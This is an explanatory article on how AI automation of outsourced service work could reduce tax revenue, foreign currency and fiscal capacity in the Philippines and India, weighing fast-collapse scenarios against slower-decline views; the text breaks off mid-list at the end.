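# Public finances of developing countries if AI replaces outsourced service work

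## Outsourced service work and how it supports public finances

Outsourced service work is work that people in one country do for clients in another over telephone and data lines, such as answering customers' calls, coding hospital bills and maintaining a bank's software. India and the Philippines have the largest industries, and millions of people there make a living from them. The two governments also depend on this work, but most of the revenue reaches them indirectly, through taxes on workers' wages and spending and on office rent. If AI took over the work quickly, that revenue would fall just as the dismissed workers began to need help. Whether the governments could cope with both at once depends on their tax systems, their supply of foreign currency, their ability to borrow and their ability to get money to people, as well as on what AI can do.

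### The work and its buyers

The trade goes by several overlapping names. Business process outsourcing (BPO) means contracting out routine functions such as customer support, billing or payroll. Filipinos call their whole sector IT-BPM (information technology and business process management), which includes software, animation and in-house centres as well as BPO. A global capability centre (GCC) does similar work, but a multinational owns the office abroad and employs the staff itself.

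Philippine statisticians define IT-BPM using a United Nations product classification, which *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025) quotes. The classification describes a "bundled service package" of information technology, labour, machinery and facilities that together run a business process for a client. The client pays for answered calls or processed claims, so a supplier can in principle replace people with software and still sell the same service.

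The table gives the main segments in the Philippines in 2025, from *Industry Overview* (2026) by the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), the industry's trade body.

| Segment | Typical work | Workers | Revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact centres and business processes | Customer support, accounting, human resources | 1.68 million | 33.9 |
| IT and digital services | Writing, maintaining and testing applications | 190,000 | 6.1 |
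| Health care services | Medical coding, billing, claims | 200,000 | 4.5 |
| Global capability centres | Any of the above, for the parent company | 270,000 | 8.7 |
| Animation and game development | Production, post-production, testing | 15,600 | 0.2 |

The rows add up to more than IBPAP's total of 1.89 million workers because they overlap. Contact centres, IT, animation and games alone account for almost exactly that total, so the rows for health care and GCCs must include many of the same people. Nearly nine in ten workers are in the contact-centre and business-process segment, which does much of the sector's repetitive work.

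The buyers are mostly companies in rich countries. About two-thirds of developing countries' digitally delivered exports go to high-income countries, according to the World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025). The Philippines depends more on a single market. North America accounts for 65–70% of its sales, according to IBPAP. Banks, insurers and other financial firms are among the biggest customers, followed by retailers, technology and media companies, and health care.

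These companies send work abroad mainly to cut costs, at least for call answering, payroll and medical coding. For cybersecurity or data analysis, Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite scarce skills as another reason, and some clients want overnight cover. Low wages alone would not have brought this work to the Philippines, because agents who talk to American customers have to speak English easily. Philippine schools have long taught in English. According to Schwellnus, in *Sustaining growth and stability amid headwinds*, an OECD chapter on the Philippine economy, the country began with simple data entry in the 1980s and moved into software in the 1990s. The industry took off after the government opened telecommunications to competition in the mid-1990s and set up economic zones with tax holidays for foreign investors.

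Foreigners own most contact-centre firms in the Philippines and tend to buy up the local ones that succeed. Bjurman Bergman and Wang point out that foreign-owned firms send profits home and make their decisions overseas. Tax holidays also limit what the government can collect from the employers, so workers are the more dependable source of revenue.

### How large the sector is

IBPAP puts the Philippine sector's revenue at US$40.3 billion and its workforce at 1.89 million in 2025, and forecasts US$42.3 billion and 1.94 million for 2026. Its scenarios for 2028 range from 1.85 million to 2.14 million workers, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Schwellnus puts the sector at 3.7% of all jobs and its exports at about 8% of GDP in 2024. The 8% compares sales with GDP and is not the sector's share of the country's output,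 since part of the revenue pays for equipment and services that the firms buy from others.

Official figures are far lower than IBPAP's. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* reported 849,058 workers in the sector and revenue of ₱848.5 billion. For the same year, IBPAP reported 1.45 million workers and revenue of US$29.5 billion, which U and colleagues convert to roughly ₱1.6 trillion, nearly double the official figure. They suggest that the difference may arise because the samples include different firms, and note that the official survey covers only the formal sector. No one has publicly reconciled the two sets of figures, so any estimate that multiplies tax per worker by the number of workers depends heavily on which count it uses. The official survey is the better source for pay and costs per worker, but IBPAP's figures are the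 only recent totals.

India's industry is several times larger and harder to define. Bjurman Bergman and Wang count more than 5 million workers. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Budget FY 2026-27* (2026), a government briefing, India exported US$348.4 billion of services from April 2025 to January 2026, and services exports equalled 10% of GDP in the first half of that financial year. Software makes up over 40% of services exports, and software and business services together make up over 65%. If those shares held over the ten months, they come to about US$139 billion and US$226 billion. The larger figure is closer to outsourced service work in the broad sense, although it includes management consulting that few people would call outsourcing.

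According to the same briefing, India had more than 1,700 GCCs with over 1.9 million staff as of the 2024 financial year. These in-house centres alone employ about as many people as the entire Philippine sector. But the Philippines is more exposed relative to the size of its economy. Software exports are worth about 4% of India's GDP and the wider group 6.5%, compared with 8% for the Philippines.

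### Which countries count as low-income

Neither country is formally low-income, although writers on AI and outsourcing often call both that. The World Bank classifies economies each July by gross national income per person in the previous year. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the current upper limits as US$1,175 for low income, US$4,635 for lower-middle income and US$14,375 for upper-middle income.

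The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that the Philippines moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income in July 2026, after five years in which GDP grew by an average of 5.8% a year. Its income per person was US$4,850 in 2025, according to the Inquirer's *Does new upper-middle income status reflect PH reality?*. A fall of about 4.5% would take the country back below the threshold. India remains lower-middle income at US$2,760 per person, as the Free Press Journal's *Five Indian states cross World Bank's upper-middle-income threshold* reports. A country's income group helps determine whether its government can borrow on easy terms, but it can change for reasons that have little to do with public finances. Togo, for example, left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census had cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%.

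From here on, "low-income" has only its formal meaning, and "developing" covers every country below the high-income line. The low-income group includes Madagascar, Rwanda and Uganda, according to the July 2026 list reproduced in the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). Madagascar already sells call-centre and data work to French-speaking clients, while Rwanda and Uganda have tried to attract outsourcing firms to provide jobs for school-leavers and graduates. Their sales are a tiny share of the world total. Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that the 44 least-developed countries, a United Nations group that overlaps heavily with the low-income one, supplied 0.2% of the world's digitally delivered exports in 2023. Unreliable power, slow internet and a shortage of skills raise the cost of doing the work there.

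### From a lost job to the treasury

Suppose a contact-centre agent in Davao, in the southern Philippines, earns the sector average, which in 2021 was ₱440,411 a year, or roughly US$670 a month at 55 pesos to the dollar. The employer then loses a contract to an AI system and dismisses the agent.

The government loses income tax first, within weeks, because the employer had been withholding it from each month's pay. The permanent loss depends on what the agent does next. Schwellnus cites an average manufacturing wage of about US$270 a month in 2024, well under half of the agent's old pay. Because the first part of income is tax-free, a worker who takes such a job may owe no income tax.

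Both the employer's and the worker's social contributions stop in the same month. These contributions go to social insurance funds rather than the general budget, and they entitle the worker to later pensions and benefits, so lower future obligations offset part of the loss. The funds still have to find cash in the meantime, and they may owe the agent an unemployment benefit just as the contributions end.

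Outsourcing workers matter more to those funds than they do to total employment. According to Schwellnus, about two-thirds of employed Filipinos do not contribute to the social security system. If nearly everyone in outsourcing does, then 3.7% of the country's workers make up about a ninth of its contributors. An agent who turns to driving a motorcycle taxi or selling food from home still earns something, but the government can no longer see or tax that income.

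VAT receipts fall more slowly. Governments zero-rate exports, meaning they charge no VAT on the sale and refund the VAT the firm paid on its inputs, so the revenue comes from workers' spending instead. (In India the equivalent tax is the goods and services tax.) After a layoff, severance pay, savings or a relative's remittances may keep that spending up for a few months. Then the household cuts back, probably on restaurant meals and a new phone before rice, and VAT receipts fall.

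Revenue from the employer's profit tax could rise or fall. If the outsourcing firm keeps its client and installs the AI system itself, it saves the wage and its profit rises. The treasury may then gain if the firm has no tax holiday and books the profit locally. In the Davao case, the client has bought the AI system elsewhere, so the local firm loses the revenue and any new profit arises abroad.

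A GCC usually sells only to its parent, so there is no market price for calculating its profit. India's 2026-27 budget proposed a "safe harbour" for IT services, under which tax officers would accept a company's declared profit if it reached 15.5% of costs. Under such a rule, each 100 rupees that a centre saves on wages reduces its taxable profit in India by 15.5 rupees, even if the saving increases the multinational's total profit.

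Outsourced service work also brings in foreign currency. IBPAP's figures imply about US$20,100 of revenue a year for each contact-centre worker, mostly from foreign clients, though not all of it stays in the country. In the 2021 official survey, pay accounted for 44% of revenue and other expenses for 42%, leaving a surplus of 14%. If the same proportions hold, each lost job removes about US$8,900 a year in wages, or about US$17,200 in wages and other expenses combined. The country's actual loss of foreign currency lies somewhere between these two figures, since firms import some of what they buy and foreign owners take much of the surplus out of the country. The loss shrinks a little further when the laid-off worker stops buying imported goods. The treasury itself receives few of these dollars, but if losing them weakens the peso, government debt in foreign currency costs more pesos to service.

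The last effects fall on people who never worked in outsourcing. The agent's landlord, the canteen that opens for the night shift, and the parents or younger siblings who share the salary all lose income. Economists summarise such effects with an output multiplier, the total output across the economy that results from one extra peso of a sector's sales. U and colleagues describe the multiplier for IT-BPM as relatively high. The effects can also be concentrated in one place. U and colleagues report that one global firm's site in Davao grew from fewer than 100 agents in November 2015 to about 1,500 a year later. A closure could reverse that growth just as fast. Much of the harm would never appear in the tax accounts, because street vendors and small landlords often pay little tax. It would instead raise the number of households that qualify for social assistance, the benefits that governments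 pay out of taxes to people they judge poor or at risk.

The treasury therefore loses revenue in stages. Withheld income tax and contributions fall at once, and VAT falls some months later. Profit tax may not fall until the next annual return, or revenue from office rents until the leases expire. A finance ministry that looked only at the first quarter's receipts would underestimate the total loss. It would overestimate the loss if it assumed that none of the dismissed workers would ever find another job.

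### Three parts of fiscal capacity

A government can meet a shock of this kind by collecting more tax elsewhere, borrowing until revenue recovers, or cutting other spending. It must also get help to the people who need it. Fiscal capacity therefore covers three separate abilities: raising revenue, borrowing, and delivering money or services to people.

Tax revenue depends not only on tax rates but also on whether the government can detect income and sales and collect tax on them. This is easier with large employers, which keep payrolls and withhold tax for the state, than with farms and market stalls. Exemptions also narrow the tax base. Schwellnus describes the Philippines' tax expenditures (the revenue it gives up through exemptions, reduced rates and tax holidays) as "pervasive".

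A government's ability to borrow depends on whether lenders expect it to repay. They consider the size of its debt, the interest on it, economic growth, and whether the country earns enough foreign currency to repay foreign lenders. Fiscal space is economists' term for how much more a government can spend or borrow without endangering its ability to repay. A government that collects little tax can still have ample fiscal space if it owes little and local banks are willing to buy its bonds.

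To support workers who lose their jobs, a government must know who they are, decide who qualifies and send the payment to a working account. More money speeds this up only so far. A ministry can sell a bond in a day, but it needs years to build a register of workers. An existing register may cover the wrong people. Many developing countries keep lists of poor households for cash transfers, but these will mostly leave out newly unemployed workers who had good salaries, such as software testers.

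Different institutions build these abilities over decades and for different reasons, so a country can be strong in one and weak in another. In Schwellnus's account, the Philippines is one such country. Its central bank holds foreign reserves worth about eight months of imports and other payments abroad, and about four times the country's short-term debt, which reassures foreign lenders. But the treasury cannot freely spend those reserves, and its deficit and debt are well above their pre-pandemic norms. The country also starts out weak on delivery, because most workers do not belong to its social security system.

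Philippine GDP shrank by about 9.5% in the pandemic year of 2020, one of the deepest recessions in the region. Schwellnus attributes most of the contraction to long lockdowns and the country's reliance on services. He adds that the government's limited capacity to support incomes left the country more exposed than its neighbours. Remittances helped to sustain household spending, and outsourcing employment kept growing, from 1.30 million workers in 2019 to 1.32 million in 2020 and 1.45 million in 2021, by IBPAP's count. If AI rapidly replaced outsourced work, the country would lose the support that outsourcing provided in that recession.

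## The case that the jobs will go faster than governments can respond

Outsourcing kept growing in 2020 because foreign clients still wanted cheap labour. Some analysts and investors expect AI to end that demand within a few years, before governments can replace the lost revenue or set up ways to support laid-off workers.

Their argument begins with the industry's main selling point, which is cheap labour. In a newsletter, the Indian broker Zerodha describes the pitch of the country's IT firms as taking work that costs US$150 an hour in New York, giving it to much cheaper engineers in Bengaluru and keeping the difference. Philippine contact centres bring in roughly US$10 for each hour a full-time agent works. An AI system that handles the same calls for less removes the main reason to send the work abroad. The newspaper column *AI, not Trump, biggest risk to BPOs* points out that AI tools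 can now talk to customers in many languages, so fluent English protects Filipino agents less than it did.

Workers can compete with AI by accepting lower pay only as long as that pay covers their living costs. Retraining may not help much, because AI may soon be able to do the new job too, whether a dismissed call-centre agent learns medical coding or a programmer moves into supervising AI. On this view, workers displaced by earlier machines could move into new industries because those industries still needed people.

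The Philippine sector's clients are also concentrated in North America and in a few industries such as banking. Most big companies set their budgets in the last months of the year. If several clients decide in the same budget season that AI is good enough, many contracts could end or shrink within months of each other. Even a client that stays may threaten to switch to AI to get a lower price.

When these jobs go, revenue and foreign currency fall while more people need help. An article in ThePrint argues that this has begun in India. It links slower growth in IT exports to weaker consumption, softer house prices in the IT cities and pressure on the rupee. Workers who lose their jobs can draw on savings, which delays the fall in their spending. A finance ministry that waits to see that fall in the figures loses months it needed to find the workers and arrange payments to them.

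### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version of the argument is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional investment memo dated 30 June 2028. Citrini Research, a financial research firm, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah and published it on 22 February 2026. They call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they wanted to explore a risk that investors had neglected.

Most of the memo concerns the United States. AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025, and companies begin to lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. One imagined company cuts its spending on employees from US$100 million to US$70 million and raises its spending on AI from US$5 million to US$20 million, so its total costs fall by US$15 million. Because companies can spend more on AI while cutting their total costs, a recession does not slow the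 process. By June 2028, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

India takes up one paragraph, and events there run in this order:

1. Indian IT firms start out exporting more than US$200 billion of services a year, which helps to pay for the goods that India imports.
2. The cost of running an AI coding agent falls to little more than the cost of electricity, and foreign clients cancel contracts with Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro at an increasing rate through 2027.
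3. India's services surplus, the amount by which its sales of services abroad exceed its purchases, "evaporated".
4. The rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months.
5. By the first quarter of 2028 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, has begun "preliminary discussions" with New Delhi.

The paragraph gives no figure for the exports lost, so readers cannot check whether the loss would justify an 18% fall. It also leaves out India's tax revenue and the dismissed workers. The crisis it describes is a shortage of dollars, and readers have to infer the damage to the budget.

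A weaker currency would normally help exporters. If the rupee lost 18%, an Indian engineer on the same rupee salary would cost a foreign client 18% less in dollars, and some clients would come back. This would slow the job losses only while clients are comparing Indian engineers with other people, or with AI at a similar price. The scenario therefore requires AI to be both good enough to replace Indian labour and far cheaper. Competition would also have to force AI suppliers to pass their low running costs on to customers.

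The essay alarmed investors, and India's main index of IT shares fell by as much as 5.3% on the following Tuesday, its worst fall since August 2023, according to ThePrint's *Indian IT stock selloff deepens on AI scare after Citrini report* (2026). Raghavendra (2026) argues that currency markets are already pricing in the threat from AI, while Mishra (2026), in *Shorting the Indian Rupee*, recommends betting against the rupee because they have not priced in enough of it.

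The economics writer Noah Smith's reply on Noahpinion, *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, separates Citrini's claim about which jobs and businesses AI will disrupt from its claim about what the disruption will do to the whole economy. Smith takes no side on the first, saying he lacks the expertise. On the second, he objects that Citrini uses no explicit economic model, so nobody can see which assumptions produce the crash. He thinks a crash is unlikely and that governments would know how to deal with one. He also gives little weight to the fall in share prices, because the essay contained no news about what AI could do and traders seem to have sold the companies it happened to name.

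Other critics went further. Barro writes in *Good Things Are Good* that a crash caused by too much productivity growth "makes little sense." Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a detailed rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight.

These objections mainly concern the American crash, but India could get into trouble without one. If American companies replaced Indian contractors with cheaper software, the United States could prosper while India lost the sales. Smith's confidence in the remedies is also harder to justify for India. A government fighting a recession usually cuts interest rates and spends more, but in a country short of dollars, either step may weaken the currency further. The criticism that there is no model does apply to India, and without one the 18% is only an illustration that a government could not base a budget on.

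### BMI's warning about the Philippines

BMI, a more conventional forecaster, had raised a similar alarm about the Philippines sixteen months earlier. Darren Tay, head of Asia country risk at the Fitch Solutions research unit, told a webinar in October 2024 that "AI could invalidate the Philippines' current economic strategy". According to BusinessWorld's *Philippines’ BPO sector seen to shrink amid shift to AI* (2024), Tay said the outsourcing sector "will probably shrink" as companies adopted AI, because they could then afford to bring call centres back even to rich countries. The Philippines would lose a key source of foreign currency.

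Tay also doubted that the rest of the economy would make up the loss. BMI estimated that about a quarter of workers in the Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand hold jobs, such as basic sales work, in which AI could do many of the tasks but would do little to make the worker more productive. Far fewer hold jobs that AI would enhance. BMI added that poorer countries would struggle to pay for the infrastructure and skills they need to use AI widely, and that voters might oppose a technology that hurts more people than it helps. Tay gave no date for the decline and no estimate of its size.

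BMI has since become more pessimistic about the Philippines, but its published reasons are more familiar. In 2025 it projected that the country's current account deficit, the amount by which payments abroad exceed receipts from trade, income and transfers, would average 2.8% of GDP over three years, compared with 0.4% before the pandemic. Malaya's *HEADWINDS THREATEN TWIN LIFELINES* (2025) reports that BMI blamed a slowing world economy and American tariffs. That October BMI cut its forecast for growth in 2026 to 5.2%, citing weaker remittances, trade and investment, as well as a scandal over flood-control spending, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine growth in 2026 seen sliding to 5.2%* (2025). By September 2026 it had cut the forecast to 3.3%, which De Leon's *BMI cuts 2026 PH growth outlook to 3.3% on infra woes* (2026) attributes to the corruption scandal.

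BMI also did not expect the peso to collapse in 2026. Newswav's *PH growth outlook ‘more pessimistic’* reports that early in the year BMI forecast an average of 58.50 to the dollar, 1.8% weaker than in 2025, because of interest rates and weak foreign investment. These forecasts don't contradict Tay's warning, which concerned a longer period. They do mean that the Philippines would face an AI shock with slower growth and a wider external deficit than BMI had once expected.

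Gareth Leather of the consultancy Capital Economics has repeated the warning more recently, placing the Philippines "on the wrong side" of the AI boom, Inquirer Plus reports. The country sells less of the electronics that AI requires than its neighbours do, and it depends on an outsourcing industry that AI threatens. The consultancy ranked it 43rd of 47 economies for its ability to develop, adopt and benefit from AI.

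### Why a richer world could leave labour exporters poorer

Cheaper services make the world as a whole richer, but they could still leave an entire country worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how this could happen through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports.

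In one model, a developing country has workers but no capital. It sells labour-intensive goods abroad to buy consumer goods, and rich countries combine what it sells with their own capital. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is the world's capital, L its labour, and α the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the rest, so each worker earns (1−α)Y/L. Since the country's exports are made with labour alone, that wage is also its terms of trade.

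Automation raises α because capital takes over tasks that workers used to do. Output grows, which tends to raise wages, but workers receive a smaller share of it. For a small rise in α, labour's income changes in proportion to (1−α) × ln(K/L) − 1, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the gain from higher output, and the −1 is the loss from labour's smaller share. If the sum is negative, wages fall and the country becomes poorer in absolute terms.

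Suppose that α is 0.4 and K/L is 2 in the model's units. If automation raises α to 0.45, world output grows by about 3.5% while the labour-exporting country's income falls by about 5.1%. With the same starting values, a small advance in automation also lowers income in any country that has some capital of its own but less than about 46% of the world average per worker.

The result holds only if capital is plentiful enough for the new technology to be profitable, but not so plentiful that the gain in output outweighs the fall in labour's share. In the example, wages would rise if the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) were above about 5.3. The result also depends on the simple formula used for output, which fixes how easily capital can replace labour.

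The loss to workers is a short-run result that assumes a fixed amount of capital. Higher profits encourage investment, and if capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate stays the same, workers eventually gain. If land or natural resources are scarce, workers can lose permanently, because the owners of those resources may capture the benefits. The loss also occurs only if the technology replaces workers. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that some inventions, such as the microscope, raise the demand for labour, and that a doctor whose AI system reads the scans may still have to explain the diagnosis.

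Korinek and Stiglitz's model is awkward to apply to outsourcing because it counts the skills of trained workers as a form of capital. The labour exporter in the model is therefore more like a country of call-centre agents than one of software engineers. The model suits the Philippines better than India, although AI that writes software may devalue engineers' skills too.

Korinek and Stiglitz's model supports the pessimists on one important point about public finance. A government can tax the winners to compensate the losers when both live in the same country, but an American company that saves money by cancelling a contract in Cebu pays its taxes elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that domestic policy alone cannot make up for such losses. Their model does not support the claim about speed, however. It does not specify how long the changes take, and wages in it fall until everyone has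 work, so a finance ministry could not use it to estimate how many people would claim benefits next year.

### What should happen by the end of 2028

Some early warnings have not come true. An executive at the Philippine telecoms company Smart warned that AI could decimate the outsourcing sector within two years unless workers quickly learned new skills, according to InsiderPH's *Smart’s Martirez warns*, which cites figures from the third quarter of 2024. Two years later the sector was still adding jobs, as The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports.

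The pessimists can answer that those warnings came before AI agents could do much of the work. Citrini dates the important advance to late 2025, when many companies had already settled their budgets for 2026. If that is right, 2027 is the first year in which clients' spending plans fully reflect the new tools, and the following should happen:

- **Indian exports:** Services exports fall in dollar terms during 2027. The ten months from April 2027 to January 2028 should bring in less than the US$348.4 billion of the same months in 2025-26.
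- **The rupee and the IMF:** If events follow Citrini's scenario, the rupee falls by about 18% within four months, and India is discussing help with the IMF by the end of March 2028.
- **Philippine revenue:** The sector earns less in 2028 than the US$40.3 billion it earned in 2025. Even the industry's own downside scenario has revenue rising to US$43.3 billion, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026).
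- **Philippine jobs:** Employment falls far below the 1.85 million in that downside scenario. A drop to 1.85 million would be only about 2% from the 2025 level, and firms could manage it by leaving vacancies unfilled. A sudden loss should mean several hundred thousand jobs.
- **Public finances:** Income tax withheld from outsourcing workers falls in the same quarters as claims for unemployment benefit rise.

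Only the dates for the rupee and the IMF come from Citrini, which says they are not predictions. The other tests follow from the argument. A fall in the rupee alone would prove little, since oil prices or capital flight could also cause one. If Indian services exports and Philippine outsourcing revenue are both still growing at the end of 2028, the jobs will not have disappeared as fast as this argument requires, even if they go later.

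## The case that the sector will shrink slowly or keep growing

Many economists and industry leaders expect outsourcing revenue to keep growing through 2028, but they disagree about jobs. Some expect employment to fall by a few per cent a year as AI takes over routine tasks, which is slow enough for companies to manage by hiring fewer people. Others expect employment to rise because companies will sell more skilled work.

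NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, projects both a possible fall and a possible rise in service jobs in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). If India carries on as usual, it expects employment to fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 in technology services, and from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million in customer service. If the government, companies and universities act quickly, it expects up to 10 million jobs in technology services and up to 3.1 million in customer service. Measured from the middle of the starting range, employment in technology services would fall or rise by about 3% a year. A 3% fall in the Philippines would remove about 57,000 jobs in the first year. NITI Aayog prepared the roadmap with the consultancy BCG and the Indian industry's trade body, Nasscom, and uses it to argue for a national training programme, so its claim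 that the outcome depends on policy deserves some caution.

### When cheaper services create enough demand

J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, explained in The Straits Times in November 2026 why jobs can survive even when AI does part of the work. An AI system that helps with a customer's call need not replace the agent who has to solve the problem. But an agent with such help can handle more calls (15% more issues an hour, in one study that Punongbayan cites), so the employer needs fewer agents unless clients buy more. The arithmetic is simple:

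Employment = output ÷ output per worker

Suppose a contact centre handles 1 million calls a month with 1,000 agents. If AI lets each agent handle 30% more calls, the centre needs about 770 agents for the same number of calls. To keep all 1,000, it has to find another 300,000 calls a month.

Lower prices may bring in the extra calls. If the centre's cost per call falls in line with the productivity gain and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 23%, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in price. With an elasticity of e, employment is multiplied by 1.3^(e−1). The table shows the results for this price cut and a smaller one.

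| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if the price falls 23% | Change in jobs if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clients buy no more) | −23% | −23% |
| 0.5 | −12% | −19% |
| 1 | 0 | −14% |
| 1.5 | +14% | −10% |
| 2 | +30% | −5% |

With the full price cut, the number of jobs holds steady if the elasticity of demand is 1, because clients spend everything they save on more of the same service. The smaller cut may be more realistic. Pay made up 44% of the Philippine sector's revenue in the 2021 official survey, so a firm that saves on pay but not on its other costs per call can cut its price by only about 10%. The elasticity would then have to be about 2.5 to keep the number of jobs steady.

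Part of what clients spend also goes to AI suppliers. If that share is a tenth, an elasticity of 1 leaves employment about 10% lower, even if firms pass on all their savings. The share is likely to grow as AI does more of the task by itself.

Demand for call answering probably responds little to price. A bank's customers do not lose more cards because calls are cheaper to answer, although the bank might extend its hours or replace recorded menus with people. Demand for software is more likely to grow as prices fall, since many companies have put off projects for lack of money. Philippine firms could also win new clients by cutting prices, as Punongbayan points out, but they would gain less if their competitors used the same AI to cut theirs. In *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, Zapanta reports that Jack Madrid, the president of IBPAP, names South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Colombia,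 Costa Rica and Vietnam among those competitors.

### Why clients may take years to switch

Demand for outsourcing can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, so the speed of the productivity gain matters as much as its size. The analyst firm HFS Research assumes that demand for IT work grows by 6% a year. At that rate, a 30% productivity gain spread over five years would leave employment about 3% higher. The same gain over two years would cut employment by about 14%.

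Contracts are one reason to expect the sector to shrink slowly. Suppose a supplier's contracts last three years and a third of them expire each year. Even if every client halved its order on renewal, the supplier would lose only a sixth of its work in the first year. Contracts protect suppliers less when clients can reduce their orders or leave early, and not at all when a supplier's largest contracts all expire together.

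Clients must also decide who pays when AI makes a mistake. A faulty AI system could repeat a medical coder's single error across thousands of bills before anyone notices. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual Economic Survey, India's Ministry of Finance observes that audits, safety rules and exposure to liability impose fixed costs, which small firms find hardest to bear. It adds that unclear rules can also slow adoption by undermining trust. Other regulation would hurt outsourcing directly. Punongbayan warns that the Keep Call Centers in America Bill and similar proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any restriction takes effect. Analysts could then mistake the lost jobs for an effect of AI.

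Old software also slows the switch to AI. A bank may run its accounts on programs that few people understand, and it needs engineers to maintain those programs until it can replace them. HFS Research thinks this work is still adding jobs in IT services, but that AI will later eliminate those jobs.

AI also helps with some parts of a job much more than others. According to NITI Aayog, BCG found in more than 35 client pilots that AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall. The gain was 15–25% in writing code, documentation and testing, but at most 10% in working out what the client needs and in deploying the software. For simple applications, the gain could reach 50–60%. NITI Aayog published these figures in October 2025, just before the improvement in coding agents that Citrini's scenario is based on, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

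Few companies had fully deployed AI by 2025. The Ministry of Finance cites a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 firms in which 88% used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 7% of those users had fully deployed it. Madrid said in July 2026 that AI had not yet "scaled" and that IBPAP's members had found other work for the entry-level staff it affected. As head of the trade body, Madrid has reason to reassure clients and recruits. The low rate of full deployment may also mean that most of the effect on jobs is still to come.

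### Moving into specialised work

Those who expect job growth point out that the Philippine industry has moved into more skilled work before. The Asian Development Bank's examples include accounting and research-based services (reported in Manila Bulletin, 2026). IBPAP (2026) describes a shift "from capacity to capability" and expects GCCs, health care, banking and new foreign markets to provide most of the growth to 2028. Punongbayan sees openings in complex customer support, financial analysis, health care administration and the supervision of automated processes, all of which require knowledge of the client's business and careful handling of its data.

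The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, takes a similar view. In a commentary that BusinessWorld dates to December 2025, AMRO argued that machines cannot easily replace work that depends on empathy, subtle communication and cultural understanding. It considers GCCs and knowledge-based services less exposed to automation than routine outsourcing. In *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (2025), however, AMRO says that AI threatens low-value work. By August 2026, AMRO (2026) was reporting that AI had intensified competition in the sector, though it still expected new opportunities in higher-value services.

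The difficulty is that the more specialised segments are small. AMRO puts contact centres at 89% of the sector's jobs and 83% of its revenue in 2024. If contact centres lost a tenth of their jobs, employment in all the other segments would have to grow by about 81% to make up for it. Replacing a tenth of contact-centre revenue would take growth of about 49%, because the other segments bring in more revenue per worker. Specialised work could therefore sustain the sector's revenue even as employment falls. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since the contact-centre category also includes accounting and human resources, where some of the specialised jobs could appear.

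AMRO's optimism depends on better skills, cheaper electricity, faster broadband and looser limits on foreign ownership. It welcomes a government proposal to spend 4% of GDP a year on education, compared with an average of 3.2% over the past decade. Even if the money arrives on time, children who benefit from it in primary school will still be too young to work in 2028.

Indian IT firms such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services hope to earn money from AI itself by deploying it in American companies, according to *Indian IT industry wants to take on 'unglamorous' AI work* (Punit, 2026). They know their clients' old software, and someone has to connect the AI to it and check the results. NITI Aayog says AI could also let IT firms compete for money that clients now spend outside their IT departments, for example on drug discovery or predicting when factory machines will fail.

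This work could be profitable without employing many people. HFS Research assumes only one new job for every five that AI automates. Assuming demand also grows by 6% a year, total employment would hold steady as long as AI automates no more than about 7% of jobs a year. AI agents may also learn to do much of the deployment.

### India's Economic Survey

The *Economic Survey 2025-26*, published by India's Ministry of Finance in January 2026, concludes that AI will change the demand for labour through a "quiet, steady drift" rather than a single shock.

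The evidence for the drift comes from the United States. The ministry studied non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services there from March 2016 to July 2025, controlling for wages, interest rates and prices. After December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, employment in these industries responded less to output growth than it had before. The ministry found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector.

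In the formula above, output per worker was rising, so the same growth in output created fewer jobs. Employment can still rise if output grows faster than output per worker. The ministry says it has not shown that AI caused the change. Another possible explanation is that firms in the same industries, technology and business services, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

The ministry also thinks that firms initially hired more people to help introduce AI. It cites research by the economist James Bessen on how automation can raise employment when demand is elastic, and expects machines to begin replacing workers once the market is saturated. The statistical evidence for the extra hiring is weak, because it relies on a positive coefficient for the period after 2022. In a model of this kind, that coefficient normally describes employment when the output measure is zero, which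 never happens. The finding that the link between output and jobs has weakened is more reliable.

The ministry's warning about Indian outsourcing is sharper. It says foreign firms may no longer need India for work they once sent there, which could hollow out the industry if it adapts too slowly. It wants India to move from being the world's IT back office to supplying "AI front offices". It considers it possible but unlikely that AI will make most human intellectual work economically irrelevant, and gives no percentage.

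To manage the change, the ministry proposes an AI Economic Council, separate from the body that would oversee AI governance. The council would:

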